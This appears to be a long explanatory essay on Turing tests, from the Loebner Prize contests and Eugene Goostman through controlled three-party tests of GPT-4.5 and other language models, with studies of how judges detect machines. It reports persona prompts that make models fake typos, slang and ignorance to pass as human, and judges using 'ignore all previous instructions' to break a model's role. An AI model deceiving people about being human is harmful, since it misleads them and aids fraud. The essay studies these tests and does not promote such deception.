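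Anyone who doubted the headlines could check them against the transcripts. The museum sold transcripts of all 80 conversations, 169 pages in total, for $24 to a writer whose essay is on Gigamonkeys, a personal website.

Under the same rules, judges continued to mistake programs for people and people for programs. Education Week (1994) reports that several judges took a program for a person in 1992. The third contest had five humans and three programs, and judges mistook two of the humans, who were discussing abortion and martial arts, for programs. According to Teacher Magazine's *Answers* (1994), one judge ranked Weintraub's winning program above both of these humans.

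### Bigger springs

Shieber objected mainly to the prize itself. He compared it with the Kremer prize, which the industrialist Henry Kremer set up in 1959. It was for the first human-powered aircraft to fly a half-mile figure of eight, and a team won it in 1977 with the *Gossamer Condor*. Shieber thought that prize worked because it had a clear purpose and set a task just beyond what existing technology could do. The science of flight was already well understood, and someone had to apply it to build a working aircraft.

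He then imagined an annual prize for the highest human-powered flight, founded in 1492. The first winner straps big springs to his shoes. A year is too short to invent the wing, so everyone else builds bigger springs for the next contest. After 25 years the head of the committee announces that human flight has made little progress, since all the entrants are still making springs. Meanwhile, people who study birds and anatomy have been doing work that will eventually matter but would not win the prize. Shieber thought AI was at this stage, and suggested rewarding important discoveries in any relevant field instead.

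Loebner replied that Shieber had the incentives backwards. He argued that an annual contest that always awards a prize lets entrants think about the long term, because they know it will still be there when they are ready. He also expected weak early winners to encourage others to do better. A serious effort to fly with springs, he added, might have produced useful springs, and he cited Mozart's complaints about a painful mail coach ride in 1781. Loebner also wanted to develop the Turing test itself, a purpose that Shieber's comparison leaves out. He said people had discussed the test for decades, but nobody had worked out how to run it.

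Loebner was right that running the test would teach people about it, and the first contest alone revealed several faults in the design. But Shieber predicted much more accurately than Loebner what entrants would build, and one of the later winners set out to show this.

### Open topics

In 1995 the organisers dropped the topic limits and allowed trick questions. Hutchens (1996), in *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating*, reports that the programs did considerably worse than in earlier years. But the judges had also changed. All of them worked in or around the computer industry, most as computer journalists, so the contest can't show how much of the drop came from freer questions and how much from better questioners.

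Thomas Whalen's program won in 1994, when topics were still restricted, but did badly in 1995 when a judge strayed from the subject Whalen had hoped for. For the 1995 contest, Whalen gave it the character of a university cleaner who could barely read and worked nights, so he knew nothing of books, newspapers or evening television. The cleaner was afraid of losing his job over a stolen radio, and Whalen hoped judges would ask about that. When they did, the program answered well. But when one judge asked whether the cleaner was taking a stomach medicine, the program responded as if to an accusation of theft. It soon insulted the judge, and when the judge asked about the insult, it printed replies such as "Huh?" and "Beats me."

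Whalen found that judges preferred their own topics to those the program offered. They had little patience with "I don't know" but tolerated irrelevant replies. They agreed that the cleaner his program played had the most distinct personality of all the programs, but did not count this as a sign of intelligence. Weintraub won again. When asked who the blues singer Muddy Waters was, his program had printed a saying about people who drink only water.

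Personas like the cleaner restore the task restrictions that the organisers had abolished. Judges could still ask a program with such a persona about chess or the news, but an ignorant answer would no longer count against it. Hutchens lists several other personas, including the paranoid patient, the therapist and the young child. One entrant even made his program type so slowly that a judge could ask only one or two questions in a session.

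Hutchens then tested the contest by entering it. He allowed himself one month, February 1996, to write a program called HeX, and reasoned that something must be wrong with the contest if this beat programs that had taken years. He started by studying the transcripts of all the earlier contests. The biggest giveaway, he found, was that programs repeated themselves word for word, so he made sure HeX never did. HeX went through a fixed series of steps for each sentence it received:

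1. It looked for keywords and printed a prepared reply that it had not yet used.
2. If it found none, it checked for common judges' tricks, such as sums and nonsense words, and printed a witty retort.
3. If that failed, it called on a module that strings words together according to how often they follow one another in a body of text, and used the result if it contained enough of the judge's own keywords.
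4. As a further resort, it put part of the judge's sentence into one of hundreds of templates.

The chatbot HeX won the 1996 Loebner Prize contest. It had a prepared retort for judges who asked it to do sums, but this did not make it better at arithmetic. Judges' trick questions are useful only while builders don't know about them, and builders could learn what to expect from the published transcripts.

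The organisers kept changing the conditions. Hutchens had complained that judges could see messages appear letter by letter, so he had to fake typing speed, pauses and mistakes. The contest switched to whole messages only in 2017. Conversations lasted five minutes in 2008 and 25 minutes from 2010. Loebner also offered two larger prizes, $25,000 for success in text alone and $100,000 for a test that included sound and pictures, but nobody won either.

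In 2019 the organisers dropped the Turing test format. Members of the public, including schoolchildren, spent four days chatting with 17 programs that they knew to be programs, and voted for the ones they liked best. There were no human witnesses, so the vote could not show whether anyone would mistake a program for a person. Steve Worswick's chatbot Mitsuku won for the fifth time, and the contest then ended after 29 years. The systems that people now find hard to tell from humans came from research on language models, not from the contest's annual winners, which fits Shieber's story about the springs.

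### Cleverbot and Eugene Goostman

Two contests run by other organisers drew wide attention. At one of them, held at the Techniche festival in India in 2011, 30 judges and a large audience voted on whether witnesses were human. Cleverbot, a program by Rollo Carpenter, got a "human" vote 59.3% of the time, compared with 63.3% for the real humans.

The second figure is more useful because it shows that more than a third of the votes on real people were wrong. The 59.3% looks close to human performance mainly because the humans did so badly. The percentages are also less precise than 1,334 votes would suggest, since most of the voters were spectators. People who watch the same conversation see the same lucky or unlucky replies, so a thousand of their votes on a few dozen conversations provide much less information than votes on a thousand separate ones. Carpenter himself said that such tests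 could show only that a machine imitates intelligence.

The more famous claim came three years later, on 7 June 2014, when the University of Reading held a contest at the Royal Society in London, organised by Kevin Warwick. Thirty judges had five-minute typed conversations with five programs and with human witnesses. One program, Eugene Goostman, played a 13-year-old boy from Odesa in Ukraine. Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* reports that it convinced ten of the 30 judges, or 33%, that it was human. According to Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014), the organisers counted anything over 30% as a pass. They took this figure from Turing's forecast for the year 2000, which he had not proposed as a pass mark.

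The university's press release, *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), called the result a "historic milestone" and the first pass ever. The version on Phys.org, *First Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), described Goostman as a "supercomputer", though it was an ordinary chatbot that three programmers had started in 2001. Some journalists repeated the claim that it had passed but were more careful about what that meant. The full headline of The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer program passes Turing test* (2014) included the question of whether the program really thinks.

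Critics quickly pointed out that the persona could excuse the program's failures, since a 13-year-old boy writing in a foreign language may not know many things, make mistakes and misunderstand questions. Vladimir Veselov, one of the programmers, said they had chosen the age for much the same reason. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson then showed that the program failed on simple questions that a 13-year-old could answer even with poor English. When he asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, it put off the decision. When he asked how many legs a camel has, it suggested a number between two and four, perhaps three.

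Other programs had cleared 30% before Goostman. Weintraub's program reached 50% in 1991, and Cleverbot reached 59.3% in 2011. Warwick anticipated this objection and replied that his contest involved more simultaneous comparisons than any before it, was independently verified, and left the conversations unrestricted. The unrestricted conversations do set it apart from the 1991 contest, but the freedom to ask anything helps judges little if they have only five minutes and make allowances for a child.

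### How uncertain the results are

The program's score of 10 out of 30 was the lowest that could count as a pass. If one of those 10 judges had decided differently, the score would have been exactly 30%, which was not enough. Two years earlier, the same program had reached 29% at a Bletchley Park contest that also had 30 judges. The two results are statistically indistinguishable, although the press treated the later one as historic and the earlier one as a near miss.

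A панel of 30 judges gives only a rough estimate of how often a program fools people. If the judges are a random sample of the people who might have judged, the 95% confidence interval for ten successes in 30 runs from about 19% to 51%. This is the range of underlying rates that fit the observed result reasonably well, so the program might fool a fifth of all judges or half of them. To show with the same confidence that a program with an observed rate of 33% has an underlying rate above 30%, the organisers would have needed about 770 judges.

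Repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely, and people will hear about the pass rather than the failures. A program that fools a quarter of judges in the long run has about a one in five chance of fooling ten or more in a contest with 30 judges. If it enters four such contests, it has a 58% chance of at least one "pass".

The table compares the main results for which the number of judges is known. It includes Elbot, which won the Loebner Prize in 2008 and would have passed the 30% mark if it had fooled one more judge.

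| Program | What the judges did | Judges deceived | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARRY, 1972 | Read a pair of transcripts | 20 of 41 (49%) | 34–64% |
| RANDOM-PARRY, 1973 | Read a pair of transcripts | 35 of 69 (51%) | 39–62% |
| Weintraub's program, 1991 | Chatted for about 7 minutes on one topic | 5 of 10 (50%) | 24–76% |
| Elbot, 2008 | Chatted for 5 minutes on any topic | 3 of 12 (25%) | 9–53% |
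| Eugene Goostman, 2014 | Chatted for 5 minutes on any topic | 10 of 30 (33%) | 19–51% |

Judges had the highest error rate with a program that ignored everything its interviewers typed. The test formats differ too much to rank the programs by these rates, since readers of paired transcripts would be wrong half the time just by guessing. Only Colby's tests showed what a very simple program would score under the same conditions.

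Contests are better at comparing programs that face the same judges under the same rules, if there are enough judges, but they compare skill at seeming human. They also expose judges' assumptions, such as the belief that nobody could know so much about Shakespeare. The programs' failures were often more informative than their passes. A program that cannot say how many legs a camel has lacks knowledge that almost any use would require, and a judge can find this out with one question. Before 2019, people who concluded from the contests that the entrants had little general ability were right, but they learnt this from the transcripts rather than the scores.

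## Controlled Turing tests of language models

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, had the everyday knowledge that Eugene Goostman lacked and could pass many university-level exams. Once programs no longer failed on common knowledge, researchers began to run the Turing test as a controlled experiment, with hundreds of judges, random pairing and an old, weak program for comparison. Some language models now pass, and the experiments also measured how much a model's score can change while its abilities stay the same.

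### Why a third participant makes the test harder

The largest of the early tests was Human or Not, an online game that Jannai and colleagues launched in 2023. Players chatted with an anonymous partner for two minutes, taking strict turns and writing short messages, then guessed whether it was a person or a program. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 million people took part in the first month. Players guessed right in 68% of all games but in only 60% of games against programs. The programs were language models with persona prompts, which are instructions on which human character to play and how to write. The prompts gave them life stories, slang and deliberate mistakes, and had some of them leave mid-game, as a bored person might.

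Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran a series of Turing tests. In a public online test, described in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), GPT-4 with its best prompt was judged human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, scored 22%, slightly more than the 20% for GPT-3.5. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) reports a more controlled experiment with five-minute chats, in which GPT-4 was judged human 54% of the time, ELIZA 22% and people 67%.

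"People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test" counts GPT-4 as passing because judges, who called it human 54% of the time, did no better than chance at recognising it as a machine. But they called people human 67% of the time, so they could still tell GPT-4 from people to some extent. In an even mix of people and GPT-4, judges with these error rates would be right about 57% of the time.

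All these were two-party tests, so the scores also depended on how trusting the judges were. If judges cannot tell people from programs at all, a program scores 25% when they are suspicious and call only a quarter of witnesses human, but the same program scores 75% when they are trusting and call three-quarters human. The first score looks like a failure and the second like a success, even though the program is equally hard to detect in both cases.

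In a three-party test, the judge knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is human and has to choose between them. General trust or suspicion therefore no longer affects the score, and a judge who can't tell the witnesses apart will pick the machine half the time. The judge can also compare the machine's replies with a real person's instead of an imagined person's. A model that wins half its three-party games is indistinguishable from a human to those judges, which is a stronger result than being easy to mistake for one in a two-party test.

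Earlier language models did badly in this three-party format. In tests by Restrepo Echavarría and by Temtsin and colleagues, judges identified the machine more than 90% of the time. Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022) reported results from two kinds of test in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, a project they kept extending as new models appeared. Judges who read finished conversations recognised the AI speakers only 47% of the time, while judges who could question a person and GPT-3.5 side by side on topics of their own choosing identified the machine every time. The models and prompts differed between these studies, so the format can't explain the whole gap. But as with PARRY, judges who only read transcripts had a much harder task than judges who could ask questions.

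### The first three-party passes

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes the first experiment in which language models passed in this harder format. Jones and Bergen released a first version in March 2025, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a longer one in May 2026.

The participants were 126 psychology students at the researchers' university and 158 people from Prolific, which pays volunteers to take part in research. Each participant played eight games, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge saw two chats side by side, one with a person and one with a machine, and could send messages of up to 300 characters, one at a time. After at most five minutes, the judge chose which witness was human, rated their own confidence and gave a reason. The machines' replies were delayed according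 to the length of the messages, so that instant answers would not reveal which witness was the machine. The study included 1,023 games, and a typical conversation contained only eight messages.

Four machines took part: OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the older GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B and ELIZA. The basic prompt told a language model that it was about to enter a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human. It also gave background that any human participant would have, such as recent news and the rules of the game. The persona prompt added a character, a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

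Jones and Bergen preregistered the study, publicly recording their hypotheses before collecting the data, so they could not decide which comparison mattered after seeing the results. The win rate is the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

| Machine | Prompt | Win rate with student judges | Win rate with online judges | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
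| LLaMA-3.1-405B | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | Basic | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | None (fixed script) | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A machine passes this test if judges do no better than chance, but every machine would win about half its games if the judges were bored and clicked at random. The study included ELIZA to rule this out. Judges correctly picked the real person over ELIZA in 77% of games, so most of them were paying attention and could recognise a weak program.

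A small experiment also makes passing easier, and including ELIZA does not solve this problem. With the basic prompt, which gave it no persona, GPT-4.5 won 32 of 76 games (42%) against online judges. That is not significantly below 50%, so it passed with those judges by the same standard. But the result is consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 32% to 53%, and at the lower end judges would identify the human in two games out of three. With more games, GPT-4.5 might well have failed.

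Judges chose GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt over a real person in 185 of 254 games, significantly more than half among both students and online judges. LLaMA's result is less clear, because it beat people significantly among online judges but not among students.

The students judged every machine more accurately than the other group did. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students had more in common with the human witnesses, and so could ask about campus lunch spots or the latest slang. LLaMA's win rate with the persona prompt differed by 19 points between the two groups. A win rate therefore depends on the prompt and the judges as well as the model.

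The models did not depend on the five-minute limit to pass. In a second preregistered experiment, 205 online participants played 396 games that each lasted 15 minutes, with a typical conversation running to 22 messages. Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMA 56%, while ELIZA won 17%. In the five-minute games with online judges, LLaMA had won 65% and ELIZA 27%. The extra time may have helped judges a little, but differences of this size could also be due to chance.

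A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Large language models pass the Turing test* argued that nobody should call this a pass until models succeed under harder conditions. Jones and Bergen suggest several, including conversations lasting hours, expert judges, rewards for correct answers and practice with feedback. Their judges never learned after a round whether they had been right. These changes could well lower the win rates, and they would matter a great deal to someone who wants to know whether a trained fraud investigator could spot a machine. They would matter less for judging general capability, because an expert may spot machines by quirks of style that are unrelated to what a model can do.

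### What one prompt changed

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, from 36% to 73%, and raised LLaMA's from 38% to 56%. The models did not change, so GPT-4.5's chemistry knowledge and coding ability were the same in both conditions. But an observer who saw only the first result would have said that GPT-4.5 failed, and one who saw only the second would have said that it did better than real people. With the prompt, GPT-4.5's win rate was 50 percentage points higher than ELIZA's, and 37 of those points came from the prompt.

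Jones and Bergen argue that the need for a prompt does not undermine the pass. Every AI system needs instructions of some kind, including ELIZA, which follows a script that a person wrote. Without a prompt, a language model would fail for the trivial reason that it would admit to being an AI. Developers could also train a model to always behave as the prompt instructs, and then nobody would think the lack of a prompt mattered.

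A model and a prompt passed the test together, and anyone can set up the same combination. That is a good reply to anyone who says the models did not really pass, but it doesn't help someone infer a model's other abilities from its score, because part of the score came from people who knew what judges find convincing. Jones and Bergen chose the prompt and the two main models after a trial of five prompts and seven models. They then tested their choices in new games, so the 73% is not just the luckiest result of many, but it is still the score of the best combination they had found, and most combinations would have scored lower.

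In UC San Diego's article about the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the models can appear human but may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". Finnish researchers Segersven and Henttonen (2026) tested something close to this in *Cultural Competence in Context*. They described their planned experiment to ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it to write a prompt that would make a language model a credible imitator. The prompt described a Finnish student or worker aged 18 to 35 who is used to typing quickly on a phone. Its instructions were to leave some sentences incomplete, forget details, sometimes dodge questions, and avoid lists and balanced arguments. Its stated aim was to seem like an ordinary person, not to seem intelligent or helpful.

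Segersven and Henttonen then ran a three-party test in Finnish with this prompt. Thirty-six people each acted as judge and human witness at the same time. Games had no time limit and took 30 to 100 minutes. The researchers had predicted that judges would beat chance, because models train on much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. Instead, 17 judges identified the human, 16 chose the machine, and three were too unsure for their answers to be counted.

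So a recent model can work out how to seem human, at least when someone asks it to. The evidence that it fully passes the test is weaker. With 33 clear verdicts, the judges' underlying accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 67%, and near the top of that range they would usually spot the machine. Segersven and Henttonen also added one instruction to the prompt, telling the model to match the length of the human witness's answer. This removed a clue that might have exposed the model, and they say they do not know how much it helped.

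### ELIZA's tie with GPT-4o

ELIZA won 23% of its Turing test games and GPT-4o won 21%, even though GPT-4o can translate between dozens of languages, write working programs and explain a tax form, and ELIZA can do none of these things. GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt was well ahead of both overall, but Jones and Bergen found that its lead over ELIZA was not statistically significant in either group of judges.

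Some judges took ELIZA for a person partly because they expected an AI to be polite and helpful. GPT-4o was both, while ELIZA answered questions with questions and could seem rude or evasive. Judges who chose ELIZA gave reasons such as "they were sarcastic" and "I don't think AI would be so rude". They were misled by how unlike a good chatbot its replies were, which differs from the usual ELIZA effect.

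ELIZA and GPT-4o with the basic prompt won about equally often, so a win is almost no evidence of which of the two is playing. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1 to 1 in favour of ELIZA, although the two systems differ enormously in what they can do. A win favours GPT-4.5 over ELIZA by about 1.5 to 1 when GPT-4.5 has the basic prompt and by about 3 to 1 when it has the persona prompt. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on the prompt, which is only a page of instructions.

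Low scores are as easy to misread as high ones. Someone who took GPT-4o's 21% as a measure of ability would conclude that AI had made no progress since 1966, a worse mistake than believing that a model with a 73% win rate must be brilliant. In a two-party test with a persona prompt, GPT-4o passed for human 77% of the time. Both the format and the prompt changed between the two tests, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the difference, but GPT-4o's knowledge and skills explain none of it.

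Win rates also differed little between strong and weaker models. GPT-5 was newer and much more capable than LLaMA-3.1, but with the same prompt and 15-minute games, GPT-5 won 89 of 150 and LLaMA won 84 of 151. Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

ELIZA won 20 of its 73 games with the online judges, or 27%, just short of the 30% threshold that Goostman cleared in 2014. These figures can't show which program was the better imitator, because the two events used different kinds of judges and ELIZA could win only if the judge rejected a real person in the same game. But ELIZA's underlying win rate with the online judges could be anywhere from about 18% to 39%, so a program from the 1960s might clear a 30% threshold in a new test by luck alone.

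### Beating a real person

Jones and Bergen consider whether the models pass by using superficial tricks, such as slang and lower-case letters that judges don't associate with AI. They accept that style explains part of the result but argue that it cannot explain all of it. In a three-party test, a model must do more than seem plausible, because the judge is comparing it with a real person. To win half its games, it has to appear "more human than half of the real people" it meets. They conclude that a model cannot pass by tricks alone, although it might fail for superficial reasons.

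This is a serious argument, and it rules out some explanations. ELIZA relied almost entirely on tricks, and it lost more than three-quarters of its games. A model following the persona prompt has to answer whatever the judge asks, stay in character and keep its story consistent. No program before language models could do all this on open topics, and a win rate above 50% is good evidence that a model can.

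But the argument's standard is how human the real people seemed, and they had no coaching and only a few short messages to show it. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. A single win is also much weaker evidence than a high win rate, since ELIZA beat a real person in almost one game in four.

A machine can beat people at seeming human because judges have no direct way to measure how human a witness is. They compare each witness with their own ideas of how people and AI write, and choose the one that seems more human. A model can fit a judge's idea of how people write better than a real person does. Scores will therefore change as people's expectations change, even if the models stay the same. Once judges know that language models can use slang and make typing errors, a persona that relies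 on them may stop working.

All these results fit Jones and Bergen's interpretation that the Turing test measures humanlikeness and not intelligence directly. In 1950 the two were hard to separate, because an interrogator could identify a machine that couldn't add or play chess. Machines now do such things better than most people, and a witness who does them too well looks suspicious. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models won by making mistakes as a human would, not by showing how much they knew.

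The questions Jones and Bergen's judges asked support this interpretation. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games and more often made small talk. Dennett's quick probe needs a determined judge, but most of these judges did not use their freedom to ask about anything, so their verdicts provide little evidence about the abilities they never asked about.

The test has much better construct validity as a measure of humanlikeness than as a measure of general capability. Humanlikeness matters in its own right, because a fraudster who wants to pose as a stranger online needs a system that passes as human in conversations like these. Jones says in the university's article that people should be much less confident that the strangers they meet online are human. The experiment supports that warning without any assumption about what else the models can do.

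### Speech, groups and particular people

Other researchers have changed what the machine must imitate, and the results vary widely. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, tested nine systems that listen and reply in speech, including voice versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They recorded 20- to 60-second conversations between these systems and 28 volunteers, and mixed them with conversations between people. In an online game, 397 judges listened to the recordings and made 2,968 decisions about whether one of the speakers was human.

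None of the systems passed. Judges took them for people between 7% and 31% of the time, compared with 87% for human speakers in English and 70% in Chinese. Li and colleagues had helped the systems somewhat by telling some of them which role to play and discarding conversations in which a system revealed what it was. When people rated the recordings in detail, the systems came close to human level on logical coherence and on remembering what the other speaker had said. They did badly on intonation, emotional expression, hesitations such as "um", and breathing sounds. The systems therefore failed mostly on voice and manner, which is not evidence of poor understanding. The results cover systems available by September 2025, and voice technology has advanced since then.

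Di Maio and colleagues put people and machines together in online rooms of four for three minutes, without saying how many of each there were. Afterwards everyone, including the machines, had to name the humans. The 17 people were 72% accurate, and the machines were 47% accurate. Even so, half of the participants whom people named as human were machines.

This experiment used small open models with at most about 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), so the result is weak evidence about the best systems of 2026. It does show that simple writing habits can easily reveal a machine. People wrote about five words per message, while the models wrote more than three times as many, sent far more messages, and made about half as many spelling mistakes. A better prompt could reduce all three differences without making the models more capable.

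Imitating a particular person should be harder than imitating people in general. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to impersonate the lead author. It could search about 434,000 messages from ten years of his conversations, and its prompt included a personality test, notes on his writing style and a short autobiography. Twenty of his friends took part without knowing that an AI was involved, though six said when asked afterwards that they had suspected it.

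In ten rounds, the system competed against one of the friends, who was also pretending to be the author, and the judge chose the system seven times. In another 20 rounds it faced the author himself, and judges chose the real author 13 times. Both results are compatible with guessing, but they are weak evidence of the machine's success because judges did little better than guessing even when no machine was involved. In a separate study of 30 rounds, one friend imitated another, and judges who knew them both identified the right one 17 times.

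The rules largely explain this. Participants had to discuss a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and in the all-human study they risked losing their prize if they asked unrelated personal questions. A question about last year's birthday present would have settled many games immediately. Like the task restrictions in the first Loebner contest, these rules removed the questions most likely to expose an impostor. The judges had to rely on style, which the system reproduced well but overdid. One judge complained about "the overuse of emojis".

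The table compares the designs and results of these tests, with Jones and Bergen's longer experiment as a reference point.

| Test | What the judges did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, 15-minute games | Questioned a person and a machine by text | GPT-5 won 59% of 150 games |
| Segersven and Henttonen | Questioned a person and a machine by text in Finnish, with no time limit | 17 judges right, 16 wrong, 3 undecided |
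| Li and colleagues | Listened to short recordings of speech | Judges took the systems for human 7–31% of the time |
| Di Maio and colleagues | Chatted in groups of four for three minutes | People's accuracy was 72% |
| Wellyanto and colleagues | Discussed a set problem with the author and his imitator | The machine won 7 of 20 games |

Machines did best in live text conversations with a good persona prompt and worst in speech. This ranking might have been different if all these researchers had used the same models, but it shows that no single score describes how well AI imitates people. Success also depends on the community. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which a model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

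Zhang and colleagues made the broadest comparison. Their latest results, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026, cover 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges across six tasks. The three language tasks are describing a picture, saying which word another word brings to mind, and holding a conversation. The three vision tasks are naming the objects in a picture, estimating colours, and predicting where people will look. In most tasks, the judge sees a finished answer and decides whether a person or a machine produced it.

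Judges were often wrong, but an AI system's success at imitating people had almost no correlation with standard measures of its performance. In an earlier round of the project, judges found BlenderBot, an older chatbot, slightly harder to tell from a person than the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, which was much more useful for almost any other purpose. Simple machine-learning programs were much better than people at recognising AI answers, so the answers still contained differences that human judges missed.

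The standard measures also have faults. Some measures for picture descriptions, for instance, mainly check how closely the wording matches descriptions that people wrote. A low correlation between these measures and how often a system passes for human therefore does not prove that imitation is unrelated to every useful ability. But it does mean that ranking AI systems by how often they pass for human would poorly predict their ranking on the tasks themselves.

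## Experiments on the people who judge

Judges may fail to tell a machine from a person because the machine writes just as people do, or because the judges overlook differences that remain. The win rate can be the same in both cases. Zhang and colleagues' simple classifiers recognised AI answers much better than people did, which suggests that judges overlook a lot. Other experiments have measured how much judges miss and what sways them instead.

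### Differences that judges overlook

In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) used written answers to the Strange Stories test, which psychologists use to study how people understand one another. Each short story involves something like a lie, a joke or a misunderstanding, and ends with a question about what a character meant or thought. The researchers collected answers from people, GPT-4 and GPT-5, kept only the correct ones, and paired each AI answer with a human answer to the same question. They showed one pair to each of 3,824 judges, asking half to find the AI's answer and half to find the person's. Since every answer was correct, the judges could not identify the AI by a failure to understand the story.

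Zhao and colleagues first measured how much the answers differed. They scored each answer on 12 features, including length, punctuation, typing errors and repetition, and trained a simple statistical classifier to pick the human answer in each pair. The classifier was right 98.3% of the time with GPT-4's answers and 92.5% of the time with GPT-5's. GPT-5 wrote more like a person than GPT-4 did, without being told to imitate one, but the classifier could still easily tell its answers from human ones.

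In the second step, Zhao and colleagues measured how well judges found these differences. They used d′ ("d-prime"), which compares how often judges say "the first answer" when that is correct with how often they say it when it is wrong. Judges who guess score 0, and so do judges who always choose the first answer, because they say it equally often in both cases. A score of 1 means being right about 70% of the time, and a negative score means being wrong more often than right. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also acted as judges, each with pairs that included its own answers.

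| Judge and task | Pairs with GPT-4's answers | Pairs with GPT-5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| People looking for the AI's answer | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| People looking for the person's answer | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| The AI model looking for the AI's answer | 0.79 | 2.09 |
| The AI model looking for the person's answer | −1.11 | 2.01 |

People judged GPT-4's answers correctly about three-quarters of the time, but GPT-5's only about 55% to 65% of the time. GPT-5 was a far better judge, with scores close to the maximum of about 2.6. The maximum was that low because there were only eight judgments per pair in each task.

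Judges' scores fell partly because GPT-5's answers were harder to recognise, even for the classifier. They also fell because judges still gave a lot of weight to length, which had been a useful clue with GPT-4 because its answers were longer than people's. GPT-5's answers were about as long as people's, and the best clues were now dense punctuation and a lack of typing errors. Judges who often used chatbots relied on these newer clues and were better at finding GPT-5's answers.

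The comparison with the classifier is somewhat unfair to people, because the classifier learned from labelled examples while each person judged a single pair without practice. People also judged short written answers and couldn't ask follow-up questions, as they could in a live conversation. But transcripts of live conversations from Jones and Bergen's Turing tests provide similar evidence. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave various programs 557 pairs of these transcripts and asked which witness was human. The people who had held the conversations were right 55% of the time. GPTZero, a commercial detector that estimates how likely a language model is to have produced a text, was right 89% of the time, even though it couldn't ask any questions.

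GPT-4.5's messages still contained clues to their origin, which the judges missed or misread. Its high win rate therefore doesn't mean that its messages were identical to a person's.

### What judges ask and notice

Judges can use only the differences their questions reveal. Jones and Bergen sorted the judges' approaches into categories in *Large language models pass the Turing test*, the 2025 version of their study. Some games fell into several categories. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They asked directly whether the witness was human in 19%, checked its awareness of things like the weather or the game's screen in 13%, and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%.

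Judges did best when they said something bizarre to see how the witness would react, or typed a command such as "ignore all previous instructions", which can make a language model abandon its role. They did worst when they asked about the weather or human experiences. Few judges tried the better methods, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, and those who used these methods may have been better judges anyway.

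When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%). The persona prompt had prepared the models for this by telling them to leave out apostrophes and final full stops, keep most replies under five words and not pretend to know much about the world. Some of the most accurate verdicts came from judges who chose a witness because it didn't know something an AI would know. A judge who reasons this way may well find the human, but the verdict doesn't measure how much the machine knows.

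Judges also disagreed about what machines are like. Some thought ELIZA was the human because it seemed too rude to be an AI. Another judge, who was 87% confident, also picked ELIZA over a real person, but wrote that a real human would hopefully not be "this hostile", apparently referring to the person.

### What judges expect

Researchers can also change people's opinion of a machine by describing it differently. *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn, 2023) describes an experiment in which people talked to the same mental health support chatbot after hearing that it was caring, that it was manipulative or that it had no motives. People who believed it was caring found it more trustworthy and empathetic, and thought it performed better. *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* (Zewe, 2023) reports that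 the descriptions also affected how people talked to the chatbot. Someone who expects a caring chatbot may write more warmly, get warmer replies and take those replies as confirmation that it cares.

The result depends partly on what people believed, not only on what the researchers told them. People who already liked AI may have found it easier to believe the chatbot was caring, and they might have rated it highly anyway. Placebo experiments offer a cleaner comparison because researchers tell people that an AI is helping them when it is not.

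In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), participants solved word puzzles after hearing that an AI system would analyze their webcam image and choose puzzles of suitable difficulty. This description raised their expectations. In a second experiment, it also led them to rate performance more highly, but they made about as many errors as people told that nothing would adapt to them.

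Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, then tried to lower expectations. They asked people to tell letters apart on a screen and told them that an AI would adapt the screen to either improve or worsen their performance. There was no AI in either case. Participants expected to do well whichever description they heard, and a replication confirmed that the negative description did not change expectations. Participants also did slightly better when they thought an AI was present, apparently because they took in information faster.

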